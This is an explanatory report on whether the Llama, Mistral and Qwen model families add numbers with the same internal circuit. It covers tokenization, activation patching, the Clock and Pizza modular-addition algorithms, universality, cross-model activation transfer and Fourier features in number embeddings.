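# Whether LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen add numbers with the same circuit

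## The question, the three model families and how they read numbers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most such models complete "347 + 231 =" with 578, using a method they learned during training rather than one a programmer wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain the behaviour of neural networks through their internal parts, use addition as a test case because every sum has one right answer and thousands of sums are easy to generate. Much of this work relies on three families of models whose developers publish the trained weights: LLaMA (spelled Llama since its second version) from Meta, Mistral from the French company Mistral AI, and Qwen from Alibaba.

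It matters in practice whether Llama, Mistral and Qwen add in the same way, because analyzing a model's internals is slow. If they share a mechanism, a finding about Llama, such as which components produce the last digit or why certain sums go wrong, applies to Mistral and Qwen after a quick check. If they don't, each model needs its own study, and perhaps each new version of each model does too. Correct answers can't show whether the mechanism is shared, since two models can both arrive at 578 by different methods. No published study appears to run one full causal analysis of addition on all three families, so this report has to rely on comparisons that each cover only some of them.

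### The path of a sum through a transformer

All three families are transformers, the design behind nearly every current language model. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a symbol or some digits. Each token has its own vector, the embedding, which in Llama 3 8B (the version with 8 billion parameters) is a list of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream holds the sum of the embedding and the results of all the layers so far.

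Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, followed by an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the stream there, and a key and a value vector from the stream at that position and every earlier one. It scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. The MLP expands the vector into a much longer list of hidden units, called neurons, and then compresses the result back to the width of the stream.

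The embedding of "=" contains no information about 347 or 231. Attention heads have to bring information about both operands to the same position before an MLP layer can combine them. Any transformer that adds has this constraint, so some resemblance between models results from the architecture and is little evidence of what they learned.

The model predicts the next token from the last position, here the "=". After the final layer, it multiplies the stream at that position by a matrix that gives each vocabulary entry a score, its logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream has the same width in every layer, researchers can also apply this matrix after an earlier layer to see which token scores highest there, a method called the logit lens. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) used it in *Benford's Curse* to trace how the scores of wrong digits rise in the late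 layers.

### Circuits and the methods for finding them

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 MLP neurons. A circuit is the subset of such components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given task. Claiming that a model has a circuit for addition therefore implies that most of its components aren't needed to add.

The usual way to find the members of a circuit is activation patching: replacing an internal activation with the one from another prompt and measuring how the output changes. An experimenter runs the model on "347+231=" and stores all its activations, then runs it on "347+251=", where the answer is 598. In this second run the experimenter overwrites the output of one head at "=" with the stored output from the first. If the prediction moves from 598 towards 578, that head carries something about the second operand. With m as the logit of 578 minus the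 logit of 598, a common measure of the effect is

(m after patching − m in the second run) / (m in the first run − m in the second run),

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores the first answer completely.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity, such as the last digit of the sum, from a model's activations. It gives weaker evidence because a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

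A candidate circuit's faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. To measure it, the experimenter leaves the circuit intact, overwrites everything else with uninformative values (often averages over many prompts) and compares the result with the full model. If the full model gets 96 percent of sums right, the circuit alone gets 84 percent, and the model with everything overwritten gets none, the circuit's faithfulness is 84/96, or about 0.88. Even when faithfulness is high, some other subset of the model could score as well, which makes it harder to compare circuits across models.

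### How far apart the families are

The first LLaMA set the pattern for the other two families. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, took the original transformer and adopted three later improvements. RMS normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square before each attention and MLP part. The gated MLP, SwiGLU, computes each neuron's value as a product of two numbers, one of which can switch the other off. Rotary positions turn queries and keys by angles that grow with a token's position, so that the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. (These angles encode where a token stands in the text. They are unrelated to the angles that represent numbers in some accounts of addition.)

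*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes its model as LLaMA's approach with modifications. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) also presents its architecture as Llama with a few changes. One of these was grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Meta also used it in Llama 3 8B, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, and that model has the same width and the same number of layers and heads as Mistral 7B, with 14,336 neurons per layer in both. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) list the same building blocks in different proportions.

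| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 28 | 36 |
| Query heads / key-value heads per layer | 32 / 8 | 32 / 8 | 28 / 4 | 32 / 8 |
| Peculiarity of its attention | none | 4,096-token window | biases on queries, keys and values | normalised queries and keys |
| Vocabulary | 128,000 | 32,000 | 151,643 | 151,669 |
| Training tokens | about 15 trillion | undisclosed | 18 trillion | 36 trillion |
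| Digits per token | up to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models' peculiarities take up very little code. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) compares the reference implementations of several models with Llama's and finds that Qwen3's query-key normalisation adds two lines and changes two. Türkoğlu warns that such a small difference in code doesn't make the models equivalent, since two lines can greatly affect training.

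Mistral's sliding window has no effect on a sum of a few digits. In each layer, the window lets each position attend only to the 4,096 most recent ones, and a prompt of ten tokens never reaches that limit. Mistral AI later dropped the window. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) notes that version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model doesn't have it.

Qwen's biases are harder to dismiss. A bias is a fixed vector that the model adds to every query, key or value, whatever the token. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) found that for queries in a middle layer of a Qwen2.5 model, the bias was about 2.2 times as long as the part that depends on the input, so much of each query there is the same for every token. After the rotary step, this constant part generally favours some distances over others, which could help a head find, say, the digit three places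 back. Nobody seems to have tested whether Qwen2.5 uses this to add. Llama has no such biases and Qwen3 dropped them, so a Qwen2.5 result that depends on them might not hold even for Qwen3.

Less is known about the training data. Touvron and colleagues published a full breakdown of the roughly 1.4 trillion tokens used for the first LLaMA: 82 percent web text from two processed versions of the Common Crawl archive, 4.5 percent each of code, Wikipedia and books, and small amounts of scientific papers and question-and-answer pages. Later reports give less detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives shares only by type, with a quarter of its 15 trillion tokens, or about 3.75 trillion, going to mathematics and reasoning. That is more than the entire corpus of the first Qwen, which Bai and colleagues put at up to 3 trillion tokens, largely English and Chinese. They list the kinds of source but not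 the proportions. Qwen2.5 added synthetic mathematics written by earlier Qwen models, and Qwen3 had an extra training stage of about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code and reasoning. Jiang and colleagues disclose nothing about the data used to train Mistral 7B.

Outsiders therefore cannot count the written-out sums in each model's training data. Indirect evidence suggests that the numbers in the corpora follow similar patterns. Shao and colleagues counted digits in an open 22.4-terabyte web corpus, which belongs to none of the three developers, and found that the frequencies follow Benford's law, under which a number starts with digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), about 30 percent for 1 and under 5 percent for 9. They then gave six open models, including ones from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, problems whose correct answers use all ten digits equally often. The models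 still wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up over 12 percent of Mistral-7B's output, instead of the correct 10 percent. The most likely explanation is that all six models were trained on text with the same skew.

So the architectural differences are small for this purpose. On a ten-token prompt, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B differ little except in vocabulary and learned weights. Qwen differs more, with different depths and head counts, and Qwen2.5 also has biases. The training data differ much more, both in amount and in the share of mathematics, but the reports only partly disclose by how much. Because the architectures are closely related, agreement among these models would be weaker support for the universality hypothesis (that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits) than agreement between unrelated architectures.

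### 347 + 231 in each tokenizer

The models differ most in their tokenizers, and Llama 2 reads numbers more like Mistral and Qwen than like Llama 3. Touvron and colleagues split all numbers into single digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024) lists the same choice for Llama 2 and Mistral, and Bai and colleagues copied it for Qwen, crediting the two LLaMA reports. Llama 3 instead takes 100,000 of its tokens from OpenAI's tiktoken tokenizer, whose vocabulary of about that size, cl100k_base, contains every string of one, two or three digits. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, confirm that newer Llama versions have a token for each of these strings. Qwen's vocabulary was also based on cl100k_base, but the Qwen team split numbers into single digits anyway.

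Written without spaces, the sum comes out as follows.

| Model | Tokens of "347+231=" | First prediction after "=" | Steps to write 578 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 347, +, 231, = | 578 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | space, 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 5 | 3 |

Given "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 receives each operand as a single token and has to produce 578 in one step, from a vocabulary that has a token for each of the thousand three-digit strings. Nothing in the token 347 identifies its digits, so the model must have learned them from text. Mistral and Qwen receive the digits separately, but first have to determine that the 3 stands for three hundred and should be added to the 2 in 231. At "=" they need only the hundreds digit of the answer, which requires determining that the lower digits produce no carry. They then take their own 5 as input and go on to produce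 the 7 and the 8. The same prompt therefore sets the models different tasks, and experiments are needed to establish whether they solve them with different computations.

The difference also affects the experiments. In the patching example above, the answers were 578 and 598. For Llama 3 these are two distinct tokens, and a patch at "=" can push the prediction from one to the other. For Mistral and Qwen both answers begin with 5, so the same patch leaves the correct first digit unchanged even if it targets the right head. The answers first differ one step later, when the 5 is in the text and the model has to choose between 7 and 9. A researcher who applied the Llama 3 protocol unchanged to Qwen could find no circuit and wrongly conclude that Qwen works differently.

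Spaces cause a more minor problem. The extra token at the start of Mistral's row is a leading space. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports this token in a comparison of how Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B encode numbers. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 keeps a space before a number as a separate token. In "347 + 231 =", this shifts the second operand by one position, and the natural next token after "=" is a space, followed by the 5 that begins the answer.

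Experiments that need one-token answers from Llama 3 have to keep the sums below 1,000. Tokenizers of its type split longer numbers from left to right, as *Number Cookbook* (2024) describes, so 1478, the sum of 647 and 831, becomes 147 and 8. The first token then holds the thousands, hundreds and tens digits, which don't line up with the digits in either operand's token.

### The models researchers study and the models now in use

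Most work on addition in these families uses Llama 3 or 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, or Qwen2.5-7B. These are dense models, meaning that they use every parameter in every prediction, and they have about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers use models of this size partly because of hardware limits. For example, Cacioli, who studied number representations rather than addition, chose six models that would fit in 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

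The families have since added new models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes six dense models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which are close to Qwen2.5 apart from the change in attention, so findings on Qwen2.5 are most likely to carry over to these. It also describes two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to 8 of 128 MLP blocks, so the larger model uses only 22 of its 235 billion parameters for each token. Its tables list Llama 4 Maverick (402 billion parameters, 17 billion active) and Llama 4 Scout as models of this type, and Mistral AI has released others under the name Mixtral. A circuit in such a model would have to include the router, because the router determines which neurons are available for a given sum.

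At least one later Qwen version differs even more from the design that researchers have analyzed. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, with later updates) describes it as a hybrid of mixture-of-experts layers and Gated Delta Networks, which carry a fixed-size memory along the text instead of looking back at each earlier token as ordinary attention does. No head in the Gated Delta layers attends from "=" to 347, so a researcher would need a different method to find the components that move the operands.

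## What would count as the same mechanism

In 2015, Li and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* whether different neural networks learn the same representations. Olah and colleagues proposed the current form of the universality hypothesis, the idea that separately trained networks learn the same things, in 2020.

The universality hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. Under strong universality, networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits, so a description of one network fits another once someone has matched up their parts. Under weak universality, networks draw on a common family of solutions, and which one a given network learns depends on chance and design. If strong universality held for addition, a researcher could take a circuit from Llama and look for its counterpart in Qwen. If only weak universality held, the researcher would have a short list of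 candidate mechanisms and would still have to find out which one Qwen uses. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, consider the matter unresolved because nobody has systematically measured how similar the learned components are.

### Five levels of agreement

Two models can match in their answers, in how they represent numbers, in their algorithm, in how they divide the work among components, or in their individual heads and neurons, and each kind of match needs its own evidence.

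| Level | What would confirm agreement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and errors | Both models miss the same sums and give the same wrong answers, more often than their error rates predict | One model fails mainly on sums with carries, while the other fails equally often with and without them |
| Representation of numbers | A rotation fitted on some numbers also lines up the two models' vectors for other numbers | One model places numbers with the same last digit close together and the other doesn't |
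| Algorithm | Both models compute the same intermediate quantities, such as a carry, and changing one of these has the same effect on both answers | Changing the carry alters the answer in one model and does nothing in the other |
| Division of labour | Both models use attention to bring the operands to "=" and MLP layers to combine them, in the same order | One model combines digits at an earlier position, before anything reaches "=" |
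| Heads and neurons | Every important head or neuron in one model has a counterpart with the same behaviour and effect | Important components in one model have no such counterpart |

Models can match on one row of this table and differ on the next. For example, the six models that Shao and colleagues tested share a bias towards small digits, but that tells us little about how they add. Two models could also use the same algorithm but implement it with quite different attention heads.

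The last row also requires a way to match components between models, because their numbering is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the first head of layer 3 need not do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. He suggests comparing components by their function, their depth, when they appear in training, which components they work with and their position in weight space. He tried this on one of the simplest kinds of head, which attends to the token just before the current one, in four Pythia models (small open models made for research), each trained with nine different random seeds. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every copy, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions varied much more.

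### Clock and Pizza: one task, two algorithms

Small networks trained on a single task show how much the answer depends on the level at which mechanisms are compared. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. They set p to 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, and their networks learned a vector for each number.

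In the networks they analyzed most closely, these vectors lie on circles. On each circle, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. A network usually has several circles with different values of k.

The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two operands and uses the identities

cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos w(a+b)

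sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb = sin w(a+b)

to arrive at the point for the sum. Each candidate answer c then receives the logit

cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

In the example of 10 + 3 on a clock face with k = 1, the number 10 sits at 300 degrees, at (0.5, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90 degrees, at (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The answer 1 gets a logit of 1, and its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87 each.

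The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two operands, which needs only addition. The identities for sums of cosines and sines give

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2).

So the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, and these lines cut the disc into slices, hence the name. The network still has to double the angle. Its neurons can do so approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit comes out as roughly

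|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

For 10 + 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at 15 degrees, and doubling gives the correct 30. (With the absolute-value shortcut the result is about 27 degrees, which is still closest to 1.) But the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so the answer 1 gets a logit of 0.26 against 0.22 for its neighbours. The sum 7 + 6 has the same answer and a midpoint 0.97 from the centre, so its logit is much higher. The method fails when the operands are directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints for 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 are both at the centre, although the answers are 12 and 2. Other circles, on which the same operands are no longer opposite, make up for most of this. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent.

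Zhong and colleagues found the Clock algorithm in an ordinary one-layer transformer and the Pizza algorithm in a version whose attention weights they had fixed to be uniform. They attribute the difference to the Clock needing attention to do the multiplication. When they varied the strength of attention continuously, they saw a sharp switch between the two algorithms, which came at a higher strength in wider networks.

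"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logit responds to small changes in each operand's vector. The Pizza adds the vectors first, so a change to either has the same effect, and the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one operand depends on the other. On a single circle, the Clock's similarity is cos w(a−b), which averages to zero over all pairs. The Pizza network scored 99.37 percent and the Clock network 33.36 percent.

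Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a−b. It is the average spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread over all pairs. The Pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, makes its logits depend on the difference, which lowers the measure towards zero. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

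Both networks answered every sum correctly and stored numbers on circles, so the experiment looked like a counterexample to strong universality. Zhong and colleagues set aside the networks without circular vectors for later study. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular vectors, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

### The case for a single algorithm

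Two years later McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both networks carry out one abstract algorithm. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including the Clock and Pizza designs, and examined individual neurons. In the first MLP layer of every design, the input to nearly every neuron fits the formula

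cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂),

where n is the modulus, f is the neuron's frequency, and φ₁ and φ₂ are phase shifts.

McCracken and colleagues prove that such a neuron fires only when the answer belongs to a particular group of numbers. If n is 66 and f is 11, the pattern repeats every 66/11 = 6 numbers, so the neuron responds to the remainder after dividing by 6. If n is 67, no frequency divides it, and the neuron's response fades gradually from one number to the next. McCracken and colleagues call these looser groups approximate cosets. The network finds the answer where the groups for several frequencies overlap. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of n, and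 McCracken and colleagues observed this growth in both designs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and analyzed all neurons of one frequency together. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions account for over 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points form the disc of midpoints that had defined the Pizza. They also retrained the designs hundreds of times and recorded which operands made each neuron fire most strongly. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the Clock and Pizza designs were only 0.024 apart, while an MLP that adds the two vectors was 0.10 from the Pizza design and 0.12 from the Clock design. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally.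 *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, an abstract by largely the same team, reaches a milder conclusion. It reports Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both designs and Clock-like terms in their later layers and logits.

The two networks give the same answers, and both use circles. They also share an algorithm if "algorithm" means narrowing down the answer with several overlapping groups. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. If "algorithm" also covers how the logits depend on the operands, the two networks' algorithms differ, given their scores of 0.17 and 0.85. The division of labour differs by design, since one network has no adjustable attention. Their neurons are the same type but use different frequencies.

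I think the unification is convincing for the first layer, but part of the agreement comes from choosing a more abstract description, and some may come from the task itself. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives a closed helix from the commutative and associative laws alone, so any network that has learned these laws of modular addition should arrange its numbers this way. The same caution applies to language models, where finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10 and some researchers have reported a Clock.

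### How a method can produce agreement

Some methods would report agreement for almost any two models, including models that add differently.

Similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment measure how alike every pair of examples is inside each model, then compare the two sets of results. Rotating all of one model's vectors leaves the score unchanged. The comparison needs some tolerance of this kind because each model's coordinates are arbitrary, but a high score doesn't show that one model's later layers could use the other's vectors. The score also depends mostly on the largest differences between examples, so two models that arrange numbers roughly by size can score highly even if only one represents the last digit. A first control is to shuffle the number labels in one model, so that its vector for 347 is compared with the other model's vector for some random number, and recompute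 the score. The shuffle doesn't remove the effect of size, so the researcher has to subtract that separately.

Choosing the periods in advance causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher fits the vectors of 100 numbers with a straight line plus sines and cosines of periods 5, 10, 50 and 100. These nine predictors would explain on average 9/99, or about 9 percent, of the variation in pure noise. Repeating the fit with randomly assigned number labels measures this baseline. Fitting other periods, such as 7 and 13, then shows whether the chosen periods fit better than others. Even a real peak at period 10 may not mean that the model can use it, as the section on number embeddings explains.

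The architecture alone can guarantee an activation patching result. If an experimenter replaces the entire residual stream at "=" after the final layer with the one from another prompt, every transformer will produce the other prompt's output, because it computes its prediction from this vector alone. Two models could therefore show the same rise in patching effects towards the last layers without sharing anything they learned. A model with random weights is the natural control, since only effects beyond those it shows can reflect learning.

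Researchers often test only sums that the models answer correctly. This makes sense for explaining how a model succeeds, but it guarantees that the models' answers agree and discards the errors, where different methods are most likely to show. It's better to keep the errors and compare how many different models share with how many retrained copies of one model share. If two copies share as many errors as Llama and Qwen do, the models probably share errors because some sums are harder than others.

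Finally, a loose threshold lets very different circuits pass. Circuit studies generally accept a circuit that reaches about 80 percent faithfulness. The score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict test, which keeps only the circuit's connections, with a common looser one, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component the circuit uses as a source. The looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A researcher can guard against this by using the strict test and scoring random circuits of the same size.

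### How much one model differs from itself

A difference between Llama and Qwen is hard to interpret without knowing how much two separately trained copies of the same model would differ. Bali and colleagues measured this for attention heads in 26 variants of small GPT-style models. They trained 50 copies of most variants and five of the largest, which had 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Copies of a variant differed only in their random starting point.

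A head's stability is the highest cosine similarity between its attention weights and those of any head in the same layer of another copy of the model, averaged over all copies. In a model with eight layers, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the final layer. Allowing matches from other layers raised the values only slightly.

Copies of one model therefore differ most in their middle layers. Bali and colleagues also found that, in deeper layers, the unstable heads are more important than their stable neighbours, so circuits are likely to include them. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, so it is the better place to look for a shared representation.

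The figure of 0.70 isn't a benchmark for Llama or Qwen, because the models tested were far smaller, the prompts were ordinary text, and stability fell as prompts got longer. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even unrelated heads score above zero. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, also made heads considerably more stable. Still, given this result, a lack of close matches in Qwen for important Llama heads wouldn't show that the families add differently, because two copies of one model might not match either.

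Circuits also vary within a single trained model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of 136 pairs of versions, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other version's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

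Only five of these pairs involve addition, all in Llama. Three worked in both directions and two worked in only one. That suggests addition varies less than some other tasks, although five pairs are very few. There are no addition results for Qwen. The prompts used operands and answers that were each one token long, and Qwen's tokenizer encodes only single-digit numbers as one token.

Rai and colleagues also showed that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed addition prompts with prompts that ask which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. So a faithful circuit for addition could combine separate mechanisms for, say, small and large sums.

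Makou and colleagues found the opposite problem, that different circuits can do the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but these connections also worked on the other groups of tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Even repeated searches on the same group returned different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those.

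Both studies suggest that counting shared connections is a poor way to compare mechanisms. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, so overlap did not distinguish the two groups. Testing a circuit on new prompts is more informative. But nobody can run a Llama circuit directly in Qwen, because the models have different layers and heads, with no given correspondence between them.

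### Transplanting a number from one model to another

A stronger test is to take one model's internal representation of a number, insert it into another model, and see whether the second model adds with it correctly. This test builds on distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. The method searches for a causal subspace, a small set of directions in which swapping values between two prompts changes the answer as expected. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) extended it to pairs of networks by learning a rotation for each so that their causal subspaces line up.

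Suppose Llama reads "347 + 231 =" and Qwen reads "412 + 231 =", for which the answer is 643. The experimenter takes a vector g from Llama's residual stream and replaces a vector h in Qwen's with

h − VVᵀh + VUᵀg.

U and V have the same number of columns, which are perpendicular unit vectors that span the causal subspaces of Llama and Qwen, respectively. Uᵀg extracts the number from Llama as a short list of values. The term −VVᵀh removes what Qwen had in its subspace, and V writes Llama's values there, leaving the rest of Qwen's vector unchanged. If the transplant carries the first operand, Qwen should now answer 578. Qwen writes one digit at a time, and the effect would be visible in the first digit, which would change from 6 to 5.

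The location of the transplant makes a large difference. The residual stream already contains the answer just before the output, so a transplant there would work between any two models that can represent 578, however they calculated it. To test for a shared algorithm, the experimenter has to transplant operands and intermediate quantities such as carries, at a point where the second model still has to compute the answer from them.

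The test must also use operands that were not used to fit the map. Choosing 32 directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers already involves about 130,000 adjustable values, enough to make the training sums work by coincidence. Such tests can easily mislead. An older method called stitching feeds one network's activations into another through a learned map, and Grant cites work in which stitching succeeded between networks trained on notably different tasks. His own method restricts the map to rotations with a change of scale and requires transfer in both directions.

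A raw success rate means little without a floor and a ceiling. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) has a suitable index for transfers between kinds of prompt within a model. Adapted to two models, it would be

(transfer between models − transfer through random directions) / (transfer within one model − transfer through random directions).

If Llama's numbers work in Qwen 62 percent of the time, random directions work 10 percent of the time, and Qwen's own numbers work 75 percent of the time, the index is (62 − 10)/(75 − 10), or 0.8. A low index counts against a shared mechanism only if transfer within Qwen works well. Otherwise the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer or too few directions.

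*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) adds safeguards from a related problem. For example, it uses wrong operations as controls, and it builds and confirms the transfer on separate data. If Qwen is adding 347 and 231, inserting 347 where it already has 347 should change nothing, while inserting 600 there should give 831.

Nobody seems to have run this test on sums in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Grant worked mostly with small recurrent networks and two-layer transformers trained to count, and found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a failed transfer between language models on multi-step questions. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit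 Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, had more success with general prompts. They learned maps between seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and used them to transfer a probe and a steering method. Their maps match each layer of one model to a band of layers in the other, so a test that pairs single layers could miss a shared mechanism.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) found a 32-dimensional subspace for arithmetic in one of Mistral AI's Ministral models. The subspace gives only moderate control over the answer and sits three layers before the end, where the model may already have finished adding.

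## Number embeddings: the same periods in models that share little else

Researchers have the most evidence on the second of the five levels of agreement, how models represent numbers. Much of it comes from embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. Number embeddings repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in models with different developers, sizes and architectures, including Llama 3 and Llama 4. The usual test doesn't work for Mistral and Qwen because their tokenizers contain too few numbers.

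### How to find a period in a list of vectors

Llama 3 has a separate embedding for each number from 0 to 999. If we take one coordinate of these vectors and write down its value for 0, 1, 2 and so on, we get a series of 1,000 values, much like a short sound recording. A Fourier transform splits such a series into waves and measures how strong each one is. With v(n) as the embedding of the number n, N as the count of numbers and ν as the frequency in cycles per step, it computes

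F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ v(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

The exponential moves around a circle, completing one turn every 1/ν steps. Its products with the embeddings add up if the embeddings rise and fall at the same pace, and mostly cancel otherwise. The power at ν is the squared size of F(ν), summed over all coordinates, and a spike is a frequency whose power is well above that of its neighbours.

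A coordinate that is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones gives a simple example over the numbers 0 to 9. At period 2, the exponential is 1 at even numbers and −1 at odd ones, so the five even numbers contribute 1 each, giving F = 5/√10, or 1.58, and a power of 2.5. At periods 5 and 10, the exponential's values at the five even numbers are evenly spaced around the circle and sum to zero. The single spike at period 2 shows that the coordinate separates even from odd numbers. Similarly, a spike at period 10 means that the embeddings vary with the last digit, and a spike at period 5 means that they vary with the last digit's remainder after division by 5, which is the same for 2 and 7.

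Several spikes can have one cause. Suppose that over the numbers 0 to 999 a coordinate is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all other numbers. Its power is 10 at each of the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and zero at every other period. So a model that had learned only to distinguish multiples of ten from other numbers would show all the typical spikes.

### Fourier features in GPT-2-XL

The link between these periods and addition in language models goes back to Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*). They worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on sums in five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93." Both operands were at most 260, because 520 was the largest sum that was sure to be a single token. The model then got 99.74 percent of unseen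 sums right.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to show that the model approaches the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, its best guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP block into scores for the possible answers, and applied the Fourier transform to these scores. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, while attention in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers with the same remainders as 108 after division by 5 and 10. Long waves gave higher scores to all numbers near 108. No single wave is enough to produce the exact answer reliably. When the team kept only the wave of period 2, the model got the parity of the answer right 99.59 percent of the time. When they kept only the wave of period 520, its answers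 were nearly always wrong but clustered around the right one.

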